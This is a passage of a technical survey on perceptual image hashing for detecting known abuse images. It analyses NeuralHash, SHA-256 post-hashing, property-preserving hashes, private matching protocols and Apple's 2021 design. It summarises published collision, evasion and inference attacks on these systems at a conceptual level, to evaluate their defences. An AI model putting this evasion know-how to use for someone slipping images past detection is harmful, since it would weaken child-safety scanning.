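| 90% | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| 100% | 48 | 48 |

The formula stays within about two bits of a straight line. A deep network does not have to blend descriptions this evenly, but the measured lines suggest that NeuralHash nearly does.

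This regularity helps attackers. Someone who wants a picture to have a particular code can change the picture slightly and check whether its new code is closer to the target. A code also reveals a little about its picture, because similar codes tend to come from pictures with something in common.

### The function Bhatia and Meng would prefer

Bhatia and Meng compare NeuralHash with an ideal that they adapt from cryptography. A random oracle is an imaginary function that gives a random answer to each new input and repeats that answer whenever the same input returns. In their version, it also repeats the answer for similar images:

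*N(x)* = *N(x′)* if there is an earlier image *x′* with *d(x, x′) ≤ ε*,

*N(x)* = a new random 96-bit code otherwise.

Here *d* measures how different two images look, and *ε* is the largest difference that still counts as similar. With such a function, a blend's code would look random until the blend became similar to one of the two pictures, and would then jump to that picture's code. An attacker's attempts would get no closer to a target code than the same number of random pictures would. Bhatia and Meng set stricter goals for NeuralHash than for PDQ or PhotoDNA because Apple intended it to run on people's own devices, where false matches and leaks would damage trust.

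No useful function can give equal codes to all similar images, although Bhatia and Meng do not discuss this. Anyone can turn one picture into any other by changing a single colour value by one step at a time. Each picture in that chain looks the same as the next, so all of them would need the same code, including the two unrelated pictures at the ends. A function that gives two pictures different codes must therefore change its output somewhere along the chain between them, at a step nobody could see. If a system requires identical codes for a match, an attacker can evade it by moving an image across one of these boundaries.

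### How SHA-256 changes the code

SHA-256 always gives the same output for the same input, so

if *N(x) = N(x′)*, then *SHA(N(x)) = SHA(N(x′))*.

If the two codes differ in even one bit, their digests look unrelated. Bhatia and Meng justify this by treating SHA-256 as a random oracle, a standard assumption in cryptography. In the table of blends, every row from 10% to 100% would then have about 128 differing bits out of 256, instead of a steady progression.

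Two different codes could have the same digest, but this is extremely unlikely. The 2<sup>96</sup> possible codes form about 2<sup>191</sup> pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of sharing a digest, so the chance that any pair does is about 1 in 2<sup>65</sup>. Comparing digests for equality therefore gives the same result as comparing the codes, and every false match and every miss remains. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* similarly noted in 2021 that applying SHA-1 to a hash gives different-looking outputs but keeps all the original collisions.

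The digests are computed from the stored codes alone, so an operator can add the step without the original pictures, which a switch to CertPHash would require. However, an operator who keeps only the digests cannot return to distance matching without the pictures or a backup of the codes.

### Results before and after

Bhatia and Meng repeated the blending experiment and two of their three attacks with the SHA-256 step in place.

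| Test | NeuralHash alone | With SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity during blending | changes almost in proportion | about 0.5, except close to either picture |
| Near-collisions, 150 target codes | about six standard deviations above chance | much lower, but still above 0.5 |
| Guessing the class, 1,000 pictures in ten classes | above chance | about 10%, which is chance |
| Evasion, 10,000 pairs | 100% success | not repeated, since they expect no change |

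In the near-collision test, the attacker saw only the function's output and tried about 1,000 blends of 250 available pictures for each target. A standard deviation is about 0.05 for 96-bit codes, so the average similarity was about 0.8, and roughly 19 of the 96 bits differed. By comparison, the best of 1,000 random codes would have a similarity of about 0.67. The blends often resembled the target picture in colour and shape, although the attacker had only its code.

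None of the blends matched a target code exactly, so a system that requires identical codes would have rejected all of them even without SHA-256. At the 20-bit threshold Yang and colleagues used for NeuralHash, a blend with average similarity would have matched. For an exact matcher, the step's benefit is removing the feedback an attacker could use to continue towards an exact collision.

The similarities stayed above 0.5 after the change because the search keeps its best result. The best of 1,000 random 256-bit digests would agree with the target in about 60% of bits. A 60% match is no more useful to an attacker than a 50% match, since neither indicates that the underlying code is close.

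To guess a picture's class, the attacker started with 500 labelled pictures and their codes. The attack looked for weights *p<sub>i</sub>* that made the weighted sum of the known codes *h<sub>i</sub>* approximate the unknown code *h*\*:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … ≈ *h*\*.

It then guessed the class with the largest total weight. This works only if blending codes roughly matches blending pictures, and SHA-256 removes that match. Before the change, accuracy varied widely between classes and tended to be higher for uncluttered pictures with a clear subject. A test with 1,000 pictures has a random error of about two percentage points, so it could not detect a very small leak. However, nothing in the design of SHA-256 suggests that one exists.

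In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment on how much the original codes reveal. They trained neural networks on NeuralHash codes of pictures from 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks named the correct class for 4.34% of new pictures from the code alone, compared with 0.1% by chance. One network recognised 52% of pictures of websites. A single guess is unreliable, but Struppek and colleagues warn that the codes of many pictures from the same person could reveal what kinds of images that person keeps. They did not test digests, but a network trained on digests should learn nothing about a new picture unless that picture's code is identical to one in the training data.

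### Reading the code before SHA-256

The two repeated attacks used digests just as they had used codes, so the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the new step. Adapting is easy if the function runs on the attacker's own device, because the device has to compute the 96-bit code before the digest, and the attacker can read the code at that point. An attacker can also run an extracted copy of NeuralHash without the final step, as Struppek and colleagues could with the network and matrix they took from a Mac. All the attacks then work as before, and the attacker applies SHA-256 only to the finished picture. Bhatia and Meng do not discuss this possibility, although checking pictures on users' devices is the use they had in mind.

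Attackers with this access can also produce exact collisions. Struppek and colleagues altered about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, trying to give each one the same code as its closest match in a list of 20,580 dog photographs. They succeeded with 90.81%, and the average SSIM between the original and altered pictures was 0.96. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple said the extracted NeuralHash was a generic version and not the one it would use for detection. The success rate might therefore have been different in Apple's final system, but SHA-256 would preserve any collisions in either version.

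The SHA-256 step makes it harder to get the target's 96-bit code, which an attacker needs to create a deliberate collision. Someone who steals a list of digests cannot simply read the codes from it. But as Educated Guesswork points out, anyone who has a listed picture and knows the algorithm can compute its code directly. The digests therefore protect the list only against attackers who have none of the pictures on it.

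The SHA-256 step does not affect evasion, even if the attacker never sees the code, because the attacker can compare the digests of the original and the altered copy to tell whether the attack worked. Bhatia and Meng explain that evasion depends on which pictures get the same code, and SHA-256 does not change this.

### Checking whether somebody has a particular picture

A digest also does not hide a picture from somebody who already has a copy. A government that obtained the digests of a person's photographs could check for a particular political cartoon by running the cartoon through NeuralHash and SHA-256 and looking for the result. At an assumed one millisecond per picture, checking a million candidates would take about 17 minutes. The class-guessing test does not measure this risk, because it involves guessing the general subject of unfamiliar pictures. Apple's plan hid the entries in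 its list with a secret key, as Educated Guesswork describes, whereas anyone can compute SHA-256.

An attacker who doesn't have the right picture might still recover its code by finding another picture with the same code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that on faces, NeuralHash has about as many collisions as an ideal hash of only 31 bits, or about one per 1.7 billion pairs of different faces. An attacker would have to hash roughly 1.7 billion faces to expect one match with a given face's digest, which would take about 20 days on one processor at the same assumed speed. The effort could vary greatly from face to face, because some codes are much rarer than others. A match would reveal the 96-bit code, which the attacker could use to guess more about the picture. Codes from similar pictures are much easier to guess than random 96-bit strings, so SHA-256 hides them less well.

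The SHA-256 step is most useful when outsiders can see digests but cannot run NeuralHash. For example, a thief who steals a platform's records could no longer use the digests to estimate what its users' pictures show. If a platform never reveals hashes, its users have none to compare, so adding SHA-256 gives little extra protection against them.

### What exact matching misses

A platform that keeps only SHA-256 digests can match only identical NeuralHash codes, so it misses a copy if even one bit changes. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy is meant to have the same hash as the original. Struppek and colleagues measured how far NeuralHash falls short of this on about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

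| Edit | Average share of bits changed | Bits out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in colour saturation | 1% to 2% | 1 to 2 |
| JPEG compression with reasonable quality | about 2% | about 2 |
| Rotation by one degree | over 5% | over 5 |
| Shift by 32 pixels in both directions | about 11% | about 11 |
| Mirror image | 29% | about 28 |

Compression changes two bits on average, but some codes do not change at all, so some compressed copies still match. McKeown and Buchanan measured an even lower average. Rotations and shifts, however, change enough bits on average that exact matching probably misses most copies.

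Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted the misses directly on the celebrity photographs they also used for PhotoDNA. Of at least 4,629 images that should have shared a code with another, exact matching missed 64.7%. When they blurred only the faces, it missed 77.3%. As with PhotoDNA, the miss rate for true copies is probably lower. They note that allowing small differences would reduce the misses, and they read Apple's documents as permitting this, but Educated Guesswork describes Apple's matching as exact.

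False matches still occur despite so many misses. The same experiment found 12 exact collisions between different people among 202,599 unblurred photographs. Extrapolating to 100 million faces, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that 5.46% would share a code with a face that looks different. Collisions seem to be much rarer among varied pictures. The computer-vision company Roboflow compared more than 2 trillion pairs of images and found 595 with equal codes, excluding identical files. Most were edited copies that NeuralHash had correctly matched, and only two were real collisions.

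Exact matching might even miss an unaltered picture. The developer who extracted NeuralHash warned that different Apple devices can produce codes that differ by a few bits for the same picture, because rounding errors accumulate over the network's more than 200 layers. Educated Guesswork concluded that Apple would have to make the results consistent or put all the likely codes on its list. The problem may be rare in practice. When Struppek and colleagues ran 100,000 pictures through two versions of the extracted network, only one bit in one code differed, but they did not compare different phone models.

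Given these costs, an operator could also consider applying SHA-256 directly to the image file. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* suggests reconsidering ordinary cryptographic hashes if most of the known images in circulation are exact copies, but says it has no data on this. The three options compare as follows:

| System | File changed, code unchanged | One code bit changed | Deliberate collision |
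|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 of the file | miss | miss | infeasible |
| NeuralHash with a distance threshold | match | match | possible |
| NeuralHash followed by SHA-256 | match | miss | possible |

SHA-at-the-End recognises more copies than a hash of the file does, but it keeps the risk of collisions that comes with NeuralHash.

### Storing the neighbouring codes

An operator could restore some tolerance by storing the digests of all codes that are close to each original. Bhatia and Meng do not consider this, but the cost is easy to calculate. The number of 96-bit codes that differ from a given code in exactly *i* positions is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of 96. To allow up to two changed bits, the list needs

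1 + 96 + (96 × 95)/2 = 4,657

digests for each picture. The next table gives the storage for a million pictures at 32 bytes per digest. The last column is the chance that a compressed copy matches, assuming that compression changes each bit independently with a probability of 2%.

| Changed bits allowed | Digests per picture | Storage for a million pictures | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
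| 0 | 1 | 32 megabytes | 14% |
| 1 | 97 | 3.1 gigabytes | 43% |
| 2 | 4,657 | 149 gigabytes | 70% |
| 3 | 147,537 | 4.7 terabytes | 87% |

Real bit changes are not independent, so the percentages are only a rough guide. A server could store any of these lists, but storing even the list for a single changed bit would be impractical on most phones.

The matcher can reduce storage by also changing bits in the upload's code. If two codes differ in two bits, some third code differs from each of them in only one, so storing 97 digests per picture and trying 97 per upload covers up to two changed bits. Trying 4,657 digests per upload against the same list covers up to three and would take about 5 milliseconds, assuming one microsecond per digest. The computer doing this must have the upload's 96-bit code, since nobody can work out the neighbouring codes from its digest.

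Storing neighbours causes more false matches, as a higher threshold does. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect false matches among faces to increase dramatically if a system accepts near-collisions.

The extra digests would help with ordinary edits but not with determined evasion. Struppek and colleagues considered a list that includes neighbouring codes and tested how many bits a white-box attacker could change. The attack worked on every picture even when it had to change more than half the bits, and the average SSIM was still 0.96. Allowing three changed bits out of 96 would therefore make no practical difference to such an attacker.

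PDQ hashes have far too many neighbours. At PDQ's recommended threshold of 31 bits, each picture would need about 10<sup>40</sup> digests. Dividing the work between the list and the upload would still require more than 10<sup>23</sup> stored digests per picture and about 10<sup>25</sup> attempts per upload. An operator could instead allow only three changed bits, which would require about 2.8 million digests per picture. This would cover many recompressed copies but few small thumbnails or watermarked copies.

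PhotoDNA has the same problem. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect its codes to match exactly only when the images are identical, because the codes are so long. A system that hides PDQ or PhotoDNA codes but still recognises edited copies needs cryptography that can compare distances between codes without revealing them.

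## Cryptographic matching that tolerates small differences

Two cryptographic methods can test whether two perceptual-hash codes differ in at most a few bits without comparing them directly. A robust property-preserving hash turns each code into a digest that still allows this test, even when an attacker chooses the codes. A private membership test lets a phone and a server check the phone's code against the server's list without the phone revealing the code or the server revealing the list. Both methods work on codes that have already been computed, so neither makes it harder to alter a picture enough to change its code.

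### What a robust property-preserving hash guarantees

Let *a* and *b* be two codes. A function *H* turns each into a digest, and a test *T* takes only the two digests as input. *T* should output "near" if the distance *D(a, b)* is at most *t*, and "far" otherwise. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) defines the function as robust if an attacker with realistic computing power and complete knowledge of *H* and *T* has almost no chance of finding codes for which *T(H(a), H(b))* is wrong.

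Older methods of compressing data for comparison give a weaker guarantee. They choose a function at random that is very likely to give the right answer for any pair of inputs fixed beforehand, but an attacker who sees the function first can search for pairs it gets wrong. If the digests are shorter than the codes, some different codes must share a digest, so wrong answers usually exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them, as with collisions in SHA-256.

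Boyle and colleagues built such a function for a test that allows either answer when the distance between two codes is close to the threshold. With a gap of 10% on either side of a threshold of 31, for example, either answer would be allowed for distances from 28 to 34. The function picks many overlapping groups of bits from each code, hashes each group with a cryptographic hash function, and counts how many of these hashes match between the two codes. Closer codes have more matching hashes. Boyle and colleagues also proved that no function can shorten the code by even one bit if it must give exact answers at a threshold of half the code's length.

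### A construction with polynomials

Fleischhacker and Simkin (2021), in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, closed the gap for small thresholds. Their function computes a digest in four steps:

1. It turns the code into a set of numbers. If the bit in position *i* is *a<sub>i</sub>*, the set contains 2*i* − *a<sub>i</sub>*. The code 1010 becomes {1, 4, 5, 8}.
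2. It builds a polynomial that is zero at exactly those numbers. For 1010 this is *p(z)* = (*z* − 1)(*z* − 4)(*z* − 5)(*z* − 8).
3. It records the value of the polynomial at 2*t* + 2 fixed points.
4. It records one more value, at a secret point *r*, in encoded form.

Suppose the threshold is one bit, so there are four fixed points. The code 1000 differs from 1010 in one bit and gives the set {1, 4, 6, 8}. The code 0110 differs from 1010 in two bits and gives {2, 3, 5, 8}.

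| Point *z* | 1010 | 1000 | 1010 ÷ 1000 | 0110 | 1010 ÷ 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 160 | 120 | 4/3 | 168 | 20/21 |
| 10 | 540 | 432 | 5/4 | 560 | 27/28 |
| 11 | 1,260 | 1,050 | 6/5 | 1,296 | 35/36 |
| 12 | 2,464 | 2,112 | 7/6 | 2,520 | 44/45 |

When the test divides one polynomial's values by the other's, the factors that the two codes share cancel out. For 1010 and 1000, only (*z* − 5)/(*z* − 6) remains, and the test can work out this fraction from the four ratios without knowing either code. With a threshold of one bit, the fraction may have at most one factor in the numerator and one in the denominator. No such fraction fits the four ratios for 1010 and 0110, so the test outputs "far". The real function uses remainders after division by a very large prime *q*, which stops the values from growing.

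An attacker could still look for distant codes whose ratios happen to fit a simple fraction at every fixed point. The secret point prevents this. Whoever sets up the function picks *r* and publishes *g*, *g<sup>r</sup>*, *g<sup>r²</sup>* and so on, where *g* belongs to a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover *r* from these powers. Anyone can combine the powers to get *g<sup>p(r)</sup>*, the last part of the digest, without learning *r*. If the fraction is *u/v*, the test then uses an operation called a pairing to check that

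*p<sub>a</sub>(r) · v(r) = p<sub>b</sub>(r) · u(r)*.

For distant codes, *p<sub>a</sub>v* − *p<sub>b</sub>u* is a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere. If the check succeeds anyway, *r* must be one of its roots. An attacker who found such a pair could quickly compute the roots and so find *r*, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof therefore guarantees the right answer for pairs of codes within the threshold. Some pairs of distant codes are wrongly judged near, but finding them is infeasible as long as *r* stays secret. Whoever sets up the function must delete *r*, because anyone who knows it could search for such pairs.

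### Digests longer than the codes

The digest has 2*t* + 3 parts of about log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits each. At the usual 128-bit security level, *q* must exceed 2<sup>128</sup>. For PDQ's recommended threshold of *t* = 31, the digest is therefore at least 65 × 128 = 8,320 bits long, more than 32 times the length of the PDQ code.

The security proof also relies on an assumption that was new in this exact form, although Fleischhacker and Simkin show that it follows from older ones. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaced the polynomials with a table. For each number in the set, the function adds a short vector to one cell in every row. Subtracting one table from another cancels the numbers that both sets contain, and the test then removes the remaining numbers one at a time and counts them.

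This version needs only simple additions and has no secret to delete. Its security depends on the difficulty of a well-studied problem, finding a small combination of random vectors that adds up to zero. But the digest is much longer, about (*t* + 1)*λ*² log<sub>2</sub>(2*n* + 3) bits for an *n*-bit code at security level *λ*. The table compares the sizes for PDQ with *λ* = 128.

| What the platform stores | Per picture | For a million pictures |
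|---|---|---|
| The 256-bit code | 32 bytes | 32 megabytes |
| Polynomial digest | at least 1,040 bytes | about 1 gigabyte |
| Table digest | about 590 kilobytes | about 590 gigabytes |

Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that any such digest must grow roughly in proportion to the threshold, and describe theirs as not far from optimal. That result concerns how the size grows for very long inputs, and perceptual hashes are too short to benefit. At a threshold of 31, the polynomial digest saves space only if the code is longer than 8,320 bits. For a 1,152-bit PhotoDNA code, it saves space only if the threshold is at most two bits, and PhotoDNA does not count differing bits. Fleischhacker and Simkin extend their method to codes made of larger symbols, such as PhotoDNA's 144 numbers. The extended method counts how many numbers differ but ignores by how much, which matters because recompression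 may change many of them slightly.

A platform that can store the codes themselves can compare them directly, which never gives a wrong answer. It would therefore need a property-preserving hash only to hide the codes, and the definition of such a hash does not require it to hide them. In the polynomial construction, the remaining fraction (*z* − 5)/(*z* − 6) shows that the third bit differs. Anyone who has a digest from the reference list and a code within the threshold can therefore work out the listed code exactly. Boyle and colleagues contrast their functions with fuzzy extractors, which are meant to hide their inputs but do not guarantee that distant inputs chosen by an attacker will be told apart.

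For NeuralHash with a tolerance of two bits, the polynomial digest takes at least 112 bytes, compared with 149 kilobytes for the SHA-256 digests of all neighbouring codes. However, the platform can look up a SHA-256 digest in an index, while with polynomial digests it has to compare an upload with each entry in turn.

### Testing a hidden code against a hidden list

In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the user's phone has to compute a picture's hash because the provider cannot. The provider could send the whole reference list to the phone, but anyone could then extract it. In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021) designed matching on the phone for cases where revealing the list is acceptable, and private membership tests for cases where it is not.

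In the private tests, the phone and the server exchange encrypted messages. The user doesn't learn whether the picture matched, and the protocol can also keep the list secret from the phone. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, a talk to the internet standards body, the IETF, describes what the server learns.

| Method | What the user's phone learns | What the server learns |
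|---|---|---|
| Matching on the phone | the list and the result | only what the phone reports |
| Private exact test | not the result, and optionally not the list | whether the code is on the list |
| Private approximate test | not the result, and optionally not the list | whether the code is within a set Hamming distance of a listed code |

Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, can let a server measure the distance to a code it cannot see. Suppose the phone's code is 1011 and a listed code is 1001. The phone encrypts each of its four bits separately and sends them. The server keeps the encrypted bit *x* where the listed bit is 0 and computes 1 − *x* where it is 1. Each result is an encrypted 1 if the two bits differ and an encrypted 0 if they agree. The server adds the results and gets an encrypted 1, which is the correct distance, but cannot read it. A further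 exchange compares the encrypted distance with the threshold and reveals only whether it is small enough. The exact distance must stay hidden because it would reveal more about the picture than the yes-or-no answer does.

### Time and missed copies

Comparing a PDQ code with a million entries in this way would take 256 million encrypted operations, so a practical protocol has to narrow the search. A common method is to sort the list into groups. If the server groups PDQ codes by 12 of their 256 bits, a million entries fall into 4,096 groups of about 244 each, and the test searches only the group whose 12 bits match those of the phone's code.

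The drawback is that a copy ends up in the wrong group if any of those 12 bits has changed. A copy that differs from the original by 10 bits would land in the right group only about 61% of the time. Searching three groupings, each based on a different random choice of 12 bits, would raise this to about 94%. For a copy 31 bits away, which PDQ should still match, three groupings would find the right group only about half the time. The server also must not see which group the phone needs, since that would reveal 12 bits of the code, but hiding the group takes more computation.

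Kulshrestha and Mayer describe their protocols as practical for mobile devices, with a limited additional risk of missed matches. But their approximate test takes about 27 seconds to check one picture against a list of a million, and misses almost 17% of slightly altered copies on average. That delay might be acceptable for a background check, but not for one that must finish before a message is sent. If all 27 seconds were server time, checking 100 million pictures a day would keep about 31,000 servers busy. The misses happen even without an attack, and successful evasion would add to them.

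### Guarantees that begin after the perceptual hash

Let *f* be the perceptual hash function. The whole system compares *f(x)* with *f(y)*, and the cryptography guarantees at most that the result is the same as for a direct comparison:

the answer is "near" exactly when *D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ t*.

An attacker can defeat the matching without breaking the cryptography by changing a picture's hash. Suppose the threshold is 31 bits. If an attacker alters a known picture until its PDQ code is 40 bits from the original's, the test correctly reports "far" and the picture gets through. If an attacker alters a harmless picture until its code is 20 bits from a listed one, the test correctly reports "near". A private test for exact matches would also accept the NeuralHash collisions that Struppek and colleagues produced for about nine pictures in ten.

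A guarantee for the whole system would also need a proof about *f*, such as CertPHash's proof that a small change to an image cannot move its hash beyond the threshold. The two proofs would have to use the same distance, but CertPHash adds up differences between continuous outputs, while the constructions of Fleischhacker and colleagues count differing bits.

Encrypted messaging makes the weakness in *f* easier to exploit because *f* has to run on the user's phone. Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, note that human reviewers can correct a false match but never see a picture that evaded matching.

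### What a secret list can slow down

Keeping the list and the results secret can still hinder attackers who rely on feedback. Unlike the black-box attackers in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a user in Kulshrestha and Mayer's private tests sees no distances and could learn of a match only from its consequences, such as a blocked account.

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs | Does a secret list help? |
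|---|---|---|
| Evade matching with a known picture | the picture and the hash function | no |
| Imitate a listed picture the attacker has | the picture and the hash function | no |
| Imitate a listed picture the attacker doesn't have | its code, or answers from the matcher | yes, while both stay secret |

As with SHA-256 digests, secrecy therefore protects only against people who have none of the listed pictures.

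Users also cannot check what is on a secret list. Twenning and colleagues point out that even the service provider receives only hashes, so it has to trust the organisation that compiles the list. Whoever controls the list could add a political cartoon, and a private test would find copies of the cartoon just as it finds copies of abuse images. Kulshrestha and Mayer concluded in a Washington Post article in August 2021 that the technology was dangerous. Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler (2022) later called for research on making such systems transparent and accountable without giving up their privacy guarantees, and were working on designs for private hash matching that the public could verify.

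## Apple's 2021 design with several layers

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The user's device would compare each photo with a hidden reference list before uploading it. Apple's servers would then apply three further checks: a minimum number of matches per account, a second perceptual hash, and human review. These checks made accidental matches very unlikely to lead to a false report and deliberate collisions harder to exploit, but they could not find an image that had evaded the first match.

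### From photo to report

Apple (2021) describes the whole system in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), Apple released it a week after the announcement to answer fears that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. A photo goes through six steps:

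1. The device computes the photo's NeuralHash code.
2. It looks the code up in a blinded copy of the reference list, which comes with the operating system. The device cannot read the entries.
3. It packs the code and a low-resolution version of the photo into an encrypted voucher, and uploads the voucher with the photo. The device does not learn whether the photo matched.
4. Apple's server removes the outer layer of encryption from matching vouchers. It can remove the inner layer only if the account has more than 30 matches.
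5. A second perceptual hash compares the low-resolution versions with the list.
6. A reviewer looks at the low-resolution versions. If they show CSAM, the reviewer disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The lookup accepts only identical codes, which makes private matching simpler, as Caudill (2021) points out.

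### How blinding hides the list

*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains the cryptography. Apple converts each listed code into a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. It then multiplies the point by a secret number *α* and puts the result in the table. Nobody can feasibly work out *α* from the result.

Ordinary numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose *α* is 7 and a listed picture has the number 5. Apple puts 7 × 5 = 35 in the table and also publishes 7 × 1 = 7. The device picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and computes

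*Q* = 3 × (the photo's number) + 2 × 1,

*S* = 3 × (the table entry) + 2 × 7.

The device encrypts the outer layer of the voucher with *S* and sends *Q*, but not *S*, to the server. The server multiplies *Q* by 7 and tries the result as the key.

| Photo's number | *Q* | *S*, on the device | 7 × *Q*, on the server | Outer layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (on the list) | 17 | 119 | 119 | opens |
| 6 (not on the list) | 20 | 119 | 140 | stays locked |

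The device cannot work out the listed number on the curve, although with ordinary numbers it could do so by dividing 35 by 7. It therefore cannot tell whether the table entry belongs to its photo, and it makes the same calculation in either case. If the photo is unlisted, the server's result is unrelated to the key, so the server learns nothing about the picture.

In the real system, each code points to two places in the table, and Apple fills the empty places with random points. Apple leaves out a few listed codes that do not fit, which causes some random misses, although the omitted codes change with each update. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the loss as acceptable because the system is designed to find accounts with many known images, not every known image.

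### How the threshold keeps vouchers locked

The device encrypts all its low-resolution versions of images with one key and puts a share of that key in each voucher, under the outer layer of encryption. The shares are made with threshold secret sharing, so the key can be reconstructed from enough of them, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

With a threshold of two shares, the device could hide the key on a straight line. If the key is 5 and the device picks a random slope of 3, the line is *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The first voucher contains the point (1, 8) and the second contains (2, 11). Somebody with only the first point could draw a line through it to any key, but the two points together give a slope of 3 and a key of 5. To require 31 shares, the device uses a curve that takes 31 points to determine.

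The server gets one share from each match. Once it has thirty-one shares, it can decrypt the low-resolution versions of all the matching photos, while the user's other photos stay encrypted.

The server could still count matches below the threshold by counting the outer layers that open. The device therefore replaces some real vouchers with synthetic ones, whose outer layer always opens but whose share is random. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, 95 vouchers open, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are synthetic. The server has too few real shares to restore the key and cannot identify them. Real vouchers also contain extra numbers that follow a common hidden pattern. Once there are more than 30 real matches, the server can use this pattern to separate them from the synthetic vouchers, as long as the device has not sent more synthetic vouchers than the system allows.

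This hides the exact number of real matches, but Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that a server can estimate it if it knows how often devices send synthetic vouchers. If the device in the example had a 1% chance of making each of its 7,000 vouchers synthetic, the server would expect about 70 synthetic vouchers, with a standard deviation of 8, and could estimate that roughly 25 of the 95 were real. If each device used a different, random rate, the estimate for any one user would be much less reliable.

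### What each layer protects against

The layers differ in which kinds of error they reduce.

| Layer | Evasion | Deliberate collision | Accidental match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash with exact matching | catches only copies whose code stays identical | open to attack | rare for most photos |
| Blinded table | no effect | hides target codes from people without a listed picture | no effect |
| Account threshold | makes it easier, because up to 30 matches have no consequence | attacker needs 31 matching photos | very strong protection |
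| Second hash | no effect | helps if it is secret and crafted photos do not also fool it | removes most that remain |
| Human review | no effect | stops most false reports | stops most false reports |

### Why 30 accidental matches are so unlikely

Apple set the threshold so that an account would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being over it by accident. For this calculation, it assumed that NeuralHash wrongly matches one ordinary photo in a million. A library of 100,000 photos would then have

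100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1

accidental matches on average. If matches occur independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* matches is

*e*<sup>−0.1</sup> × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!.

Adding this up for 31 or more matches gives about 1 in 10<sup>65</sup>. For a library of this size, a minimum of eight matches would meet Apple's target. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it actually stored. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* notes that the threshold implies a particular library size. The post doesn't calculate that size, but the Poisson formula gives about six million photos.

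The weak point is the assumption of independence. People often take many nearly identical photos of one scene, which can share a code. Under the protocol of Bhowmick and colleagues, each photo has its own identifier and counts separately, even if another photo has the same code. If 31 of a user's photos share a code, a single accidental match puts the account over the threshold. At Apple's assumed rate, the chance of this is about one in a million, far higher than one in a trillion. The second hash and the reviewers would then have to catch the mistake. Apple could also count distinct codes after decryption, since the vouchers contain them.

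### Apple's error figures

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches, or one in about 33 million. Apple describes its assumed rate of one in a million as two orders of magnitude more cautious, but it is only about 33 times higher than the measured rate. The discrepancy hardly matters with a threshold of 30 matches. Because three events are a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as nine in 100 million, which is still 11 times lower than Apple assumed.

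Apple also tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found no false matches. This is much weaker evidence, because a test of this size would find no false matches about one time in 20 even if the true rate were six in a million. It therefore cannot confirm the assumed rate for the kind of picture most likely to resemble those on the list. But even at six in a million, an account with 100,000 such pictures would have only 0.6 accidental matches on average.

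Open Privacy, a non-profit that examined the parameters, objects that Apple disclosed nothing about what the 100 million photographs showed, and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of image equally. The results on faces support this concern. At Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's estimated rate of one collision per 1.7 billion pairs of faces, about one portrait in 1,700 would match a list of a million such faces by accident, so a user with 100,000 portraits would have about 59 matches. This is an extreme case, since neither real libraries nor the real list consist only of close-up faces, and Apple's test used NCMEC's actual hashes. But it shows how much the error rate can depend on the pictures.

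The published figures cover only false matches. Apple's review gives no rate for missed copies.

### Crafted photos and the threshold

The one-in-a-trillion figure comes from multiplying a very small chance many times over, so it does not apply to deliberate collisions. An attacker who can alter nearly any photo to match will almost always succeed, and repeating the attack 31 times hardly reduces the chance that all the photos match. Educated Guesswork makes the same objection, calling Apple's procedure reasonable for accidental matches but useless against an attacker.

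Struppek and colleagues forced a collision for about nine photos in ten, so an attacker would need to start with about 35 photos to get 31 collisions. The threshold therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 30, which is a small obstacle for a computer.

Getting the photos into somebody's library is a larger obstacle. The victim would have to save more than 30 of them with iCloud Photos switched on. The attacker would also need a listed picture or its hash, and possessing such pictures is a crime in many countries. Even then, the attacker could not be sure that a given picture was on the list, because Apple included only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions.

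### The second hash

Apple added the second hash to reject harmless photos altered to match NeuralHash. It runs on Apple's servers and processes only the low-resolution versions of photos from accounts over the threshold.

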